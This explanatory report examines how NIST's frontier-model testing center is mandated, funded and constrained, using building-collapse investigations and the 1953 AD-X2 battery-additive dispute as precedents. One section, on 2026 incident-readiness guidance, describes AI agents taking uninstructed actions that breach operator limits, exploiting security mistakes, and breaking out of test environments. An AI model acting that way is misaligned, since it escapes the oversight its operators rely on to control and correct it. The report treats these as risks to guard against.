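# Government Testing of Frontier AI Models by a Standards Agency: What the Mandate Allows and What It Rules Out

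## The agency, and how model testing came to be placed in it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the United States government's measurement laboratory. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. Since November 2023 it has also housed a unit that tests frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In this report, "the Center" refers to the unit under all three names.

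### What NIST does

Most of NIST's work has nothing to do with AI. According to the services listed on its website, NIST calibrates other people's instruments, supplies reference materials (samples of known composition that laboratories can use to check their readings), keeps official time, runs an office of weights and measures and accredits laboratories. It also maintains the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of security flaws in software. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for federal agencies, describes NIST's purpose as promoting American "innovation and industrial competitiveness" through measurement science, standards and technology. NIST was helping industry long before it was asked to test AI models.

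NIST is a non-regulatory agency. It does not write rules that bind private companies, grant licenses or impose fines. Its information-processing standards for government computers are binding only on federal agencies. Other bodies can enforce the specifications NIST writes, as states do with fuel pumps. NIST publishes a handbook of specifications for commercial measuring devices, which includes how much the volume a fuel pump delivers may differ from the volume it displays. States adopt the handbook into their own law. A state or county inspector then draws fuel into a calibrated can and reads the volume. If the pump gives short measure, the state can take it out of service, which NIST has no power to do.

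The handbook in this example is a standard, a published specification or method that others can follow and be checked against. Drawing the fuel and recording what comes out is an evaluation. Comparing the result with the permitted error is conformity assessment, the general name for checking by test, inspection or certification whether a product meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or auditor, such as the laboratory that calibrates the can, is competent to do this work. Licensing would require official approval before anyone could open a pump to customers.

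An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop the model from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. An evaluation done before public release is called a pre-deployment test. The Center has carried out many evaluations, but NIST is still writing the equivalent of the handbook. In late 2026 NIST was seeking public comment, due by February 22, 2027, on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person attempting a task. Judging by its title, even that draft appears to cover how to test for uplift, not how much is too much.

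### From the Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Center began with President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on October 30, 2023. The order said that safe AI requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". Two days later Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, told a summit in Britain that the United States would launch an institute to evaluate the known and emerging risks of frontier models (Rappler, *US to launch AI safety institute*).

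Raimondo's department listed the institute's tasks the same day in *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023). The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers environments to test for emerging risks. It would also work with the counterpart that Britain was setting up at the same time. The next day, NIST (2023) called for members of a consortium to support the development of evaluation methods. The institute had a presence in the San Francisco area by May 2024, when Raimondo published a strategic vision for it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

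The Center gained access to the models on August 29, 2024, through two memoranda of understanding, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the Center see major new models before and after release. The Center planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with the British institute. A joint American and British pre-deployment test followed, as did a second public draft of the Center's guidelines.

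President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Center outlived the order behind it, though not under the same name. On June 3, 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, announced that it would become CAISI, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out a new mission. The Center was to:

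- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
- assess American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition in AI;
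- look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate evaluation with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and others;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

This list repeatedly mentions "security" but never "safety." It no longer includes authenticating AI-generated content or providing testing environments for outside researchers. The last item, which has no counterpart in the 2023 announcement, makes a measurement body also an advocate for American companies against foreign regulators. But the work that matters most for frontier models did not change much. The Center would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, and Lutnick kept it within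 NIST.

In July 2025 the administration published its national AI strategy, America's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, the president used the plan to task the Center with collaborating with leading American AI developers. Meanwhile, the Center took up the work on foreign systems that Lutnick had assigned. It evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later that year GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download the weights of these models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the Center needed no agreement with their makers. The Center also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, that provides for evaluation during federal procurement.

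In March 2026, the Center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented slides that show how its leadership ranked these jobs. They list five focus areas: the spread of AI through the American economy, an international environment that favors American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Testing unreleased models for dangerous capabilities is not listed separately and would have to come under the fourth or fifth.

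Yet that side of the work was growing. On May 5, 2026, the Center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The two 2024 agreements remained in place, but the Center had renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*).

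In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, left it to the director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals-intelligence service, to determine which models cross a classified threshold of cyber capability. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) that same month would also place model testing at NIST, but with a basis in statute. It would require the commerce secretary to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" there within 60 days of enactment. If a center rests only on a secretary's announcement, another announcement can change its mission or abolish it, and a statute would make that harder.

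The Center's latest name, CAISSI, comes from an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that SI covers exactly what existing law defines as AI. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, and it exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The day after the signing, NIST revised its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now titled "Super intelligence". The Center took its new name that autumn. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still said AI in early December.

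The new term "SI system" can mislead because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, while NIST documents from late 2026 use "SI system" for any AI system. The mission did not change with the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

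### Why officials chose NIST

In 2023, officials justified placing the work at NIST by its expertise and its ability to bring outside groups together. Raimondo said the department would "build on NIST's long history of developing standards". Laurie Locascio, then director of NIST, spoke of the talent in and around the agency and expected the institute to "bring industry, civil society and government agencies together". Raimondo put the need for partners more bluntly at the British summit: "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up." When the first agreements with companies came, NIST again cited its legacy of more than 120 years in measurement science.

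NIST is a natural choice if the aim is an evaluation that another laboratory can repeat with the same result, as the Biden order demanded, because it has spent a century on repeatable measurement. Companies also already knew it as a body that helped them and did not fine them. But its work on gallons and seconds is evidence that it can measure a quantity once people agree on what it is, and with AI models much of the difficulty lies in deciding what to measure.

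In 2025, Lutnick also appealed to expertise, saying Commerce would use its "vast scientific and industrial expertise" to understand these systems. But he complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long passed under the guise of national security, and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is hard to tell which limits he meant, since NIST's guidance for AI companies had been voluntary under Biden as well. Under his statement, the Center was now to serve industry as its "primary point of contact" in the government. The mission does not mention civil society, which Locascio had named as a partner.

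By May 2026, the stated reason was measurement quality. Chris Fall, the Center's newly appointed director, said, "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI."

None of these officials, in the statements that accompanied the announcements, gave NIST's lack of power over companies as a reason to put the tests there, though they may have taken it for granted. The preference behind it became explicit in September 2026, on the day of the super-intelligence order, when Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That day's accord was also voluntary, and company leaders promised internal controls and outside audits with no stated penalty for breaking the promise, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact,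 backs more data centers* (2026).

Two administrations that agreed on little else about AI have thus kept the testing of frontier models in an agency that can measure and recommend but cannot forbid. Whether that was wise depends on four questions. The first is whether the Center, which works under the commerce secretary and gets its models from the companies it tests, can reach and publish a finding that either of them dislikes. Fall claimed this independence for the Center's science. The second is what would make a developer change anything after a bad result when the Center cannot compel it to. The third is how far this lack of power leads companies to cooperate, as it is supposed to, and whether they will keep cooperating once other parts of the government can punish them for what the tests find. The fourth is how much of a model, its safeguards and its training the Center gets to see,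 for how long, and with what staff and computing power.

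## What the law lets a standards agency do

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. NIST could have five powers over frontier models: to measure them and publish the results, to recommend voluntary practices, to write standards that bind federal agencies, to accredit testing laboratories, and to compel private companies to hand over materials or make changes. Congress has given NIST the first four in some form. It has not given NIST the power to compel AI companies, though NIST has part of that power when it investigates building collapses.

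### Testing, publishing and recommending

Most of NIST's authority to test comes from the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) (15 U.S.C. 272). Congress wrote the first version in 1901, and the statute has since grown to list 13 functions and 32 activities. NIST may develop methods for testing equipment and systems, research test methods for computers, advise government and industry on technical problems, and publish data that matter to the public and are not available elsewhere. The final item lets it do anything similar that its director thinks appropriate. Testing an AI model and publishing the result fits easily within this list, although the list does not mention AI models.

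NIST may test products, but nothing in section 272 obliges a company to provide one, so the Center needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. To arrange access, NIST can use its broad statutory power to sign contracts on whatever terms it "may determine appropriate". NIST may also certify measuring apparatus and reference materials, but its listed powers do not include certifying that a commercial product is safe to sell.

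Congress addressed AI in a separate provision, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, which took effect in January 2021. It requires NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI, take part in the bodies that write them, and maintain a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework, published in January 2023, may not require anyone to use particular products, and it does not automatically bind even federal agencies. A bill introduced by Representative Ted Lieu (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require them to use it.

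The law allows NIST to do the work closest to the Center's but does not require it. NIST may support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems and on "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks". Since 2022 it has also been allowed to set up testbeds to study how systems fail or come under attack. If a commerce secretary ended the testing of frontier models, NIST would still have to maintain its risk framework, but this provision would not require anyone to resume the tests.

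The provision does not mention the Center under any of its names. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service identified mandatory pre-release testing only in proposed legislation, and late that year NIST still attributed the Center's 2025 re-establishment to Lutnick's decision. Congress appears not to have passed a statute specifically for the Center by early December 2026.

### Binding agencies and accrediting laboratories

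NIST's standards can be binding when they concern the security of the government's own computers. NIST drafts these standards after consulting other agencies, including the National Security Agency, then sends them to the commerce secretary with advice on how far to make them compulsory. The U.S. Code bars NIST from requiring a specific product or technical solution. The secretary has six months to decide. Minimum security requirements must be binding. The president may reject or change any standard but may not delegate that decision (40 U.S.C. 11331). National security systems follow separate rules.

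This power extends to some private contractors, although it is usually summarized as "binding on federal agencies only". The U.S. Code defines a "federal information system" to include one that a contractor runs for an agency, so an AI developer that operated a model on an agency's behalf would have to meet any binding security standard that covered the system. The secretary could in principle set security requirements for AI in government this way. But those requirements would not cover the version that the same developer sold to the public, or the decision to release the model at all.

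Accreditation has a weaker statutory basis. Section 272 does not mention it, though it does direct NIST to coordinate public and private conformity assessment. NIST runs its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) under separate regulations, 15 C.F.R. part 285. Laboratories apply voluntarily and pay fees. These rules do not obviously prevent NIST from accrediting private laboratories that test AI models, but an accreditor needs an agreed method to check a laboratory against.

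### Whose standards, and whose secrets

Congress has also told federal agencies to favor technical standards that industry helps write. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996, directs agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. The act also made NIST responsible for coordinating agencies' use of private standards.

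OMB's Circular A-119, revised in 2016, explains how agencies should apply this preference. Under the circular, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by general agreement, which need not be unanimous. The circular counts test methods as technical standards, so the preference extends to evaluations. If such a body agreed on a way to test models for hacking ability, an agency that needed that kind of test would ordinarily have to use the body's method over one the Center had devised. The Center has plenty of room to write its own methods until consensus methods exist, but the companies whose models are being tested will have had a chance to help design any consensus method.

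A different body of law governs what the Center may reveal. Under the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, at 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory and an outside party can sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and other resources, but not money. It may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information obtained from its partner, and the act sets no end date for that duty. Information that the joint work produces gets weaker protection. If it would have been confidential coming from the partner, the laboratory may choose to withhold it for up to five years after its development, even from someone who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act.

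A model's weights and training details would fall under the indefinite duty of confidentiality. Evaluation results would more likely fall under the five-year rule. That protection is optional, but five years is longer than any model has stayed at the frontier. It is less clear which of the Center's agreements qualify. NIST describes the one with OpenMined, a nonprofit, as a CRADA. The 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI qualify only if their substance meets the act's definition. Other law protects trade secrets in either case. The Congressional Research Service observed that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

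Keeping a test result secret does not stop other officials who learn it from using it against the company. Under section 272 of the U.S. Code, when a company gives NIST information to help it develop voluntary cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, no federal, state, tribal or local agency may use that information to regulate anyone. The AI provision has no such protection. Congress wrote the infrastructure protection for drafting standards, which is different from evaluating one company's product, though a developer could try to argue that it covers a test of its model's hacking ability.

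### Compelling evidence after a collapse

NIST has some power to compel, although the usual description of it as an agency with none fits everything covered so far. A year after the World Trade Center fell, Congress passed the *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002), which lets NIST's director send a team of investigators when a building failure has killed many people or could have. The team should be in place within 48 hours if practicable, and it must include at least one NIST employee as well as outside experts.

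With credentials and a written notice, team members may enter the site, inspect any related record, test the debris and take it away. The director may hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and sign subpoenas. If someone ignores a subpoena, the attorney general can sue on the director's behalf, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The team's investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, except the National Transportation Safety Board's and criminal inquiries. In 2022 Congress gave it priority over civil lawsuits as well, as the current U.S. Code shows.

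The team must find the likely technical cause, recommend changes to building standards, codes and practices, and publish a report within 90 days of finishing its investigation. But Congress added a section to make clear that the act gives NIST no authority to require anyone to adopt a building standard or code. NIST must "promote" adoption within the federal government and "encourage" it elsewhere.

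Congress also barred the use of any part of NIST's reports on structural failures as evidence in a suit for damages over the matters they cover (15 U.S.C. 281a). Builders therefore risk less by being candid with investigators, but victims' lawyers lose what might have been their best evidence. Because the bar applies only to reports from these investigations, it would not keep a Center evaluation out of a lawsuit against an AI developer.

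The Center cannot compel a company to provide evidence or to change what it does, but these are separate powers. The construction act shows that Congress can grant the first without turning NIST into a regulator. The precedent is imperfect because a building collapse is a rare event with visible victims, and the wreckage is seldom a commercial secret. Most of the Center's tests concern a working product that has harmed no one yet and that competitors would like to examine. Congress saw some risk to cooperation even with buildings. The act forbids NIST to disclose voluntarily provided safety information if it is not directly related to the failure and disclosure would discourage others from volunteering the same kind.

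### What became of the World Trade Center recommendations

The U.S. Congress applied the new powers to the work NIST was already doing in response to the September 11 attacks. The three-year investigation aimed to determine why the twin towers and a third building, WTC 7, collapsed, why deaths and injuries were high in some places and low in others, how the buildings were designed, maintained and operated, and which parts of national codes needed revision. In June 2005, NIST released its draft for six weeks of public comment. The draft contained 30 recommendations, spread over 43 reports and about 10,000 pages, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *World Trade Centre disaster study yields 30 recommendations* (2005).

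Other bodies then had to act on the recommendations, which affected about 37 standards, codes, guidelines and regulations, according to NIST's *WTC Disaster Study Recommendations* (2011). Most of the later changes came through the International Code Council, a private association that writes model building codes. States and localities decide whether to make some or all of a model code law. When the council approved changes for a 2007 supplement, NIST noted that states and localities generally adopt most provisions. The council approved another 23 changes in September 2008 and 17 more in May 2010 for the 2012 edition, according to NIST.

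Some of these changes were substantial. NIST's (2011) record of what happened to each recommendation includes an additional exit stairway in buildings over 420 feet, glowing markings along exit paths, and firefighter elevators in buildings over 120 feet. Fireproofing in the tallest buildings must now stick to the steel about seven times as strongly as before.

Other recommendations led to weaker changes than NIST had sought. NIST wanted codes that would prevent progressive collapse, in which one local failure brings down much of a building. The code council required stronger ties between structural parts, a change that NIST described as "not intended to prevent progressive collapse". NIST also recommended that tall buildings be able to survive an uncontrolled fire without collapsing, but the only result it could list was a guide it had published itself. The council required exit stairs to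 be half again as wide in large new buildings with sprinklers, but then seems to have allowed the old width again in those that also have a voice alarm system.

As of August 2011, NIST had listed no outcome for about a dozen of its 30 recommendations. In one of these, NIST had recommended that owners who are exempt from local building codes have an independent third party certify the safety of their buildings instead of approving their own work.

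NIST compiled the list itself, and it does not prove that NIST caused every change. The record is still good for an agency that could only encourage changes, but the process was slow. The main changes reached the model codes between 2007 and 2012, six to eleven years after the attacks, and local governments then had to adopt them. A recommendation about AI that took as long would concern models that had been out of use for years.

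NIST needed only to persuade, because building codes already existed, along with a council to revise them, officials to adopt them and inspectors to enforce them. No such system exists for the Center's recommendations.

### Asking for notice of an AI incident

In October 2026 the Center published its closest equivalent to a safety program for building AI systems, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with limited human supervision.

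The guidance introduces the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits or oversight its operator has set. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking do not count. The three agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident but did not. The construction act has no obvious counterpart to the near-miss, because it can apply when nobody died, but only after a building has failed.

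NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers give an agent no more access than its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route the rest through a monitored gateway. Developers should be able to shut an agent down quickly, and should design their security on the assumption that agents "will frequently locate and exploit" mistakes in it. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators. After an incident, the developer should coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

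A developer that notified nobody of an incident would face no penalty from the Center. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment, the Center would depend on the developer to report it and to provide the logs voluntarily. It could study whatever the developer shared, but it could not check whether that was everything. NIST has stronger powers when a building fails. After an office tower collapse, it could send investigators to the site and subpoena the engineering drawings within two days.

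NIST is planning more guidance. In November, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarized a May meeting of more than 400 participants. Its list of future work includes updating NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, looking at how companies share information about incidents, and clarifying who is responsible for what. The list does not include a power to investigate, which NIST cannot give itself.

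### Limits that Congress set and limits it did not

The limits on what a standards agency can do come from statute, budget and custom, though the Center's critics and defenders often treat them as one thing. A limit is statutory if Congress forbade something or never granted the power to do it. Custom includes any habit, contract term or instruction that officials could change without Congress or more money.

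| Limit on the Center | Source | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot demand a model, records or testimony | Statute | An act of Congress, as for buildings |
| It cannot bind private developers or stop a release | Statute | An act of Congress |
| It cannot reveal trade secrets that a partner supplies under a CRADA | Statute | An act of Congress, or the partner's consent |
| It can test only so many models, for so long | Budget, and the access developers grant | More money, and better terms |
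| It works mainly on "demonstrable" national-security risks | Custom | A new instruction from the secretary |
| It withholds results that no law makes confidential | Custom | Different agreements, or a decision to publish |
| It does not say how much risk is too much | Custom | A decision by the Center's leadership |

Only limits set by statute can come from the agency's standards mandate, and some statutory limits do not. For example, a licensing agency would also have to protect trade secrets.

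Funding would also constrain any tester, wherever Congress put it. In the AI provision of the U.S. Code, Congress authorized $64 million for NIST's work in this area in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, and nothing for later years. These figures are ceilings, not actual funding. Congress can keep paying for work after its authorization expires, but the money is then easier to question each year. NVLAP is less exposed because it does not depend on annual appropriations. When appropriations lapsed, NIST stopped updating most of its website but exempted the sections for programs with other funding, including NVLAP.

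Custom is the easiest of the three to mistake for law. The law does not require the Center to measure models and leave the judgment to others, although an agency without regulatory powers may feel that it should. Such restraint may be prudent, since developers can withdraw their models. Section 272 lets NIST advise industry on technical problems, and after the World Trade Center investigation NIST urged states and cities to "adopt and aggressively enforce" code provisions on exits and sprinklers in existing buildings. The Center could publicly recommend that a named company hold a model back, as long as it kept the developer's secrets and honored its agreements.

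## Independence from political superiors and from industry

Calling a testing body independent can mean that no politician can choose or dismiss its head at will, that it can publish its findings, that its funders have no stake in the results, or that it can obtain what it tests without the maker's permission. A body may meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a laboratory whose director has a job for life still depends on a company if that company decides which models the laboratory may examine.

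The 1953 dispute over AD-X2, a battery additive made of salts, severely tested the argument that an agency without enforcement power should be more independent than a regulator. According to that argument, a company has little reason to pressure or capture such an agency, because a bad finding does not take its product off the market. The agency also gains nothing by finding fault, because it collects no fines and has no licensing power to protect.

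### The AD-X2 tests

A lead-acid car battery left discharged for a long time grows hard crystals of lead sulfate on its plates and then barely takes a charge. Slow, repeated charging can often revive it. Companies began selling powders for the same purpose around 1915. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, began testing them in 1919 and never found one that helped, according to NIST's official account, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*. The bureau published this finding in 1931 without naming any brands.

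Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer from Oakland, began selling a battery additive called AD-X2 in the late 1940s. His consultant, Merle Randall, had co-written a standard textbook on chemical thermodynamics. The bureau's chemists found that AD-X2 was a mixture of magnesium and sodium sulfates, essentially dried Epsom and Glauber's salts, which they already knew to be useless in batteries. Ritchie had many satisfied customers, but his instructions told them to charge the battery slowly. The question was whether the powder did anything that slow charging alone would not.

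The bureau's policy was to test commercial products only for other government agencies and not to name brands. Ritchie told customers that the general verdict did not cover AD-X2 because the bureau had never tested it, although it had. In 1950 the bureau departed from its policy and let the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that policed advertising, name the product in a bulletin. This helped Ritchie at first, as magazines took his side against the government and his sales rose sharply. In January 1951 the bureau published a fuller circular, and sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of that year to $40,000 in the last. Ritchie's distributors then wrote to their senators. Between July and December, 28 senators and one congressman wrote to the bureau.

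In 1952 Allen Astin, who took over the bureau that autumn, tried to settle the matter with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. The staff put AD-X2 in half of the batteries, chosen at random. Only Astin knew which ones, so the scientists taking the measurements could not favor either group. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Ritchie rejected the result, objecting to a change in the rule for replacing acid with water. Astin thought they had agreed on it, but nobody had put it in writing.

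Meanwhile, the staff of the Senate's small business committee had asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a rival test. The committee released the results in December 1952 with a commentary by Keith Laidler, a chemist whom Ritchie had hired. Laidler wrote that the results showed AD-X2 to be valuable "beyond reasonable doubt". MIT had not drawn that conclusion, and the press release left out an MIT scientist's comment that he could not connect the effects he saw with any benefit in normal use.

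The bureau repeated MIT's tests and found that MIT had used acid so dilute that it occurs only in nearly flat batteries. The bureau reproduced only one of eight reported effects, smaller bubbles during charging, and ordinary sulfate mixtures had the same effect. Harold Weber, who led the MIT tests, later told the Senate that they supported no definite conclusion about the product's commercial usefulness.

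### The dismissal of Allen Astin

On February 24, 1953, the Post Office, relying on the bureau's tests, began returning Ritchie's mail to its senders marked "Fraudulent". President Eisenhower had taken office in January, and his commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had promised a better climate for business. Weeks had also been on the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. Three days after the returns began, the postmaster general suspended the fraud order at the urging of Weeks and the committee's chairman, Senator Edward Thye.

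Weeks's department then restricted the bureau's publications. The bureau had sent a House committee a statement on battery additives without telling Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who supervised the bureau. Sheaffer impounded the remaining copies, and on March 4 he forbade the bureau to give information about additives to anyone outside government. A Commerce official told the bureau to burn its copies of the 1951 circular, then agreed to have them locked away instead. The head of the bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data to make sure it survived.

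On March 24 Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. Astin was a civil servant, but the law did not protect him because the director served at the president's pleasure. No earlier administration had used that power against the head of the bureau.

Weeks told the Senate committee a week later that the bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". Newspapers took this to mean that science should produce politically acceptable results. His better argument, which got less attention, was that a body not meant to approve or condemn products could in practice keep one off the market, and that a small businessman could not fight it. Martin (2025), a historian of science, shows in *Physics Today* that Weeks also thought he was entitled to choose who ran his agencies.

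Scientists objected at once. On April 3, bureau employees arriving at work found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the bureau's traditions (History Today's *AD-X2*). The American Physical Society and the Federation of American Scientists protested, and as many as 400 employees threatened to quit. The bureau also worked on weapons then, and the head of its weapons program warned that losing staff would set back the country's guided missile work.

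Weeks wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the bureau's work on AD-X2. The academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused to set up a committee unless Astin stayed on during the review. On April 17, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, Weeks agreed to let him stay. Two weeks later Astin spoke to about 500 physicists about the bureau's values, as APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) recounts. Weeks reinstated him in August. At the end of October the academy's committee called the bureau's testing "excellent" and found that the evidence supported the bureau's view that AD-X2 was "without merit", as Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported.

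### What saved the bureau, and what it lost

The law did little to protect the bureau. It allowed Astin's dismissal, and the only legal safeguard that helped was a visiting committee of outside scientists, which Congress had created to oversee the bureau and report to the secretary. Even the committee was slow to defend Astin. Martin found that some members had hoped to use the crisis to install a director they liked better, until they saw what Astin's removal would mean, and one member wrote to another that "Astin is now a symbol rather than anything else."

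The test results mattered less than scientists might like to think. Weeks reinstated Astin about ten weeks before the academy's committee reported, and the Senate committee never accepted that AD-X2 was useless. Thye could not believe that so many businessmen who kept buying it were fools. Martin concludes that the scientists won a political and institutional victory, which did not depend on the strength of their facts. Reputation mattered most, but Weeks's need for the academy's cooperation and Astin's mild manner also helped. Astin's more outspoken predecessor, Edward Condon, had left in 1951 after political attacks.

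Still, the bureau's reputation would have been hard to defend if its tests had been bad. Other laboratories could obtain AD-X2 and test it, and the bureau could repeat MIT's experiments and explain the difference. Repeatable results did not get Astin his job back, but the MIT report might have ended his career without them.

Astin kept his post, but as far as NIST's historian could determine, the Commerce Department never lifted its ban on distributing the bureau's battery reports. The National Bureau of Standards' own summary of the evidence, *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), was labeled "administratively restricted". NIST's director approved it for public release in October 2015.

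The findings did not stop Ritchie either. The Post Office canceled the fraud order in August 1953, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, dismissed its complaint against him in 1956. In 1960, after he had advertised AD-X2 as approved by the government, the FTC ordered him to stop making certain claims. By then the bureau was running a slower test at the request of the academy's committee. It had treated three of six cells in its own power supply and returned all six to service. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had, on average, 3.5 percent of the capacity of the others, though six cells are a small sample.

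A second committee, under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reviewed the whole bureau. On its advice, scientific societies began sending advisers to inspect each unit every year, and the weapons programs and their 2,000 people moved to the Army and Navy. The committee also wanted the secretary to share responsibility for policy on testing commercial products. A physicist writing in *Physics Today* had suggested making the bureau an independent agency if the Commerce Department exposed it to commercial pressure, but Congress passed no law in response to the affair. The bureau became safer partly because it eventually stopped testing commercial products, the work that had caused the trouble. The Center has resumed that work, and it sometimes names the products it tests.

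### Whether weakness protects a tester

The affair strongly suggests that a company can lose a lot from a finding without legal force. Ritchie's sales fell by almost half in the year of the circular, long before the Post Office stopped his mail. Other agencies could then use the bureau's results to take action that the bureau could not. Senator Homer Ferguson suggested to Astin that, with the help of the Post Office or the FTC, the bureau could "do pretty well on regulation". Astin answered that the bureau was a fact-finding organization and that those agencies did the regulating. Both had a point, because the harm a finding does to a company depends on who else acts on it.

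The bureau faced political pressure despite its weakness. Its testing for regulators cost about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 percent of its budget, yet a quarter of the Senate and a cabinet secretary intervened. There had been a similar case before AD-X2. In 1946 an earlier commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, retracted a letter in which Condon had corrected magazine claims about a waterproofing paint called Aquella. The governor of Georgia had complained on behalf of people who wanted to distribute the paint, but nobody disputed the bureau's measurements.

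Part of the argument still holds, though. The two agencies that could punish Ritchie both backed down, while the bureau never changed its conclusion. An enforcement agency under pressure can drop an order without changing its view of the facts, but the bureau had no order to drop and could have satisfied Ritchie only by disowning its own measurements.

The claim that a weak agency gains nothing by finding fault fits the bureau better than the Center. The bureau gained nothing by condemning AD-X2, although it did have thirty years of verdicts to defend, and the commentary on the MIT tests accused its chemists of being psychologically unable to give the product a fair trial. A blind test is the right answer to that charge, and Astin had already run one. The Center also has to advance American interests in AI, so a finding that a Chinese model lags behind American ones helps its own cause, even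 though the finding may well be right.

### Two directors in four months

The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center in April 2026. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post story that Slashdot (2026) excerpted. The Post's unnamed sources attributed his removal to his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration. One also said that some senior White House figures had not known of the choice in advance. Commerce officials gave Mitchell (2026) a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, saying the department had decided on someone else while Burns was still onboarding.

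That person was Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, as Commerce confirmed to Axios on July 20 (*Scoop*, 2026). NIST director Arvind Raman also became the Center's acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The Center still had no permanent director in early November.

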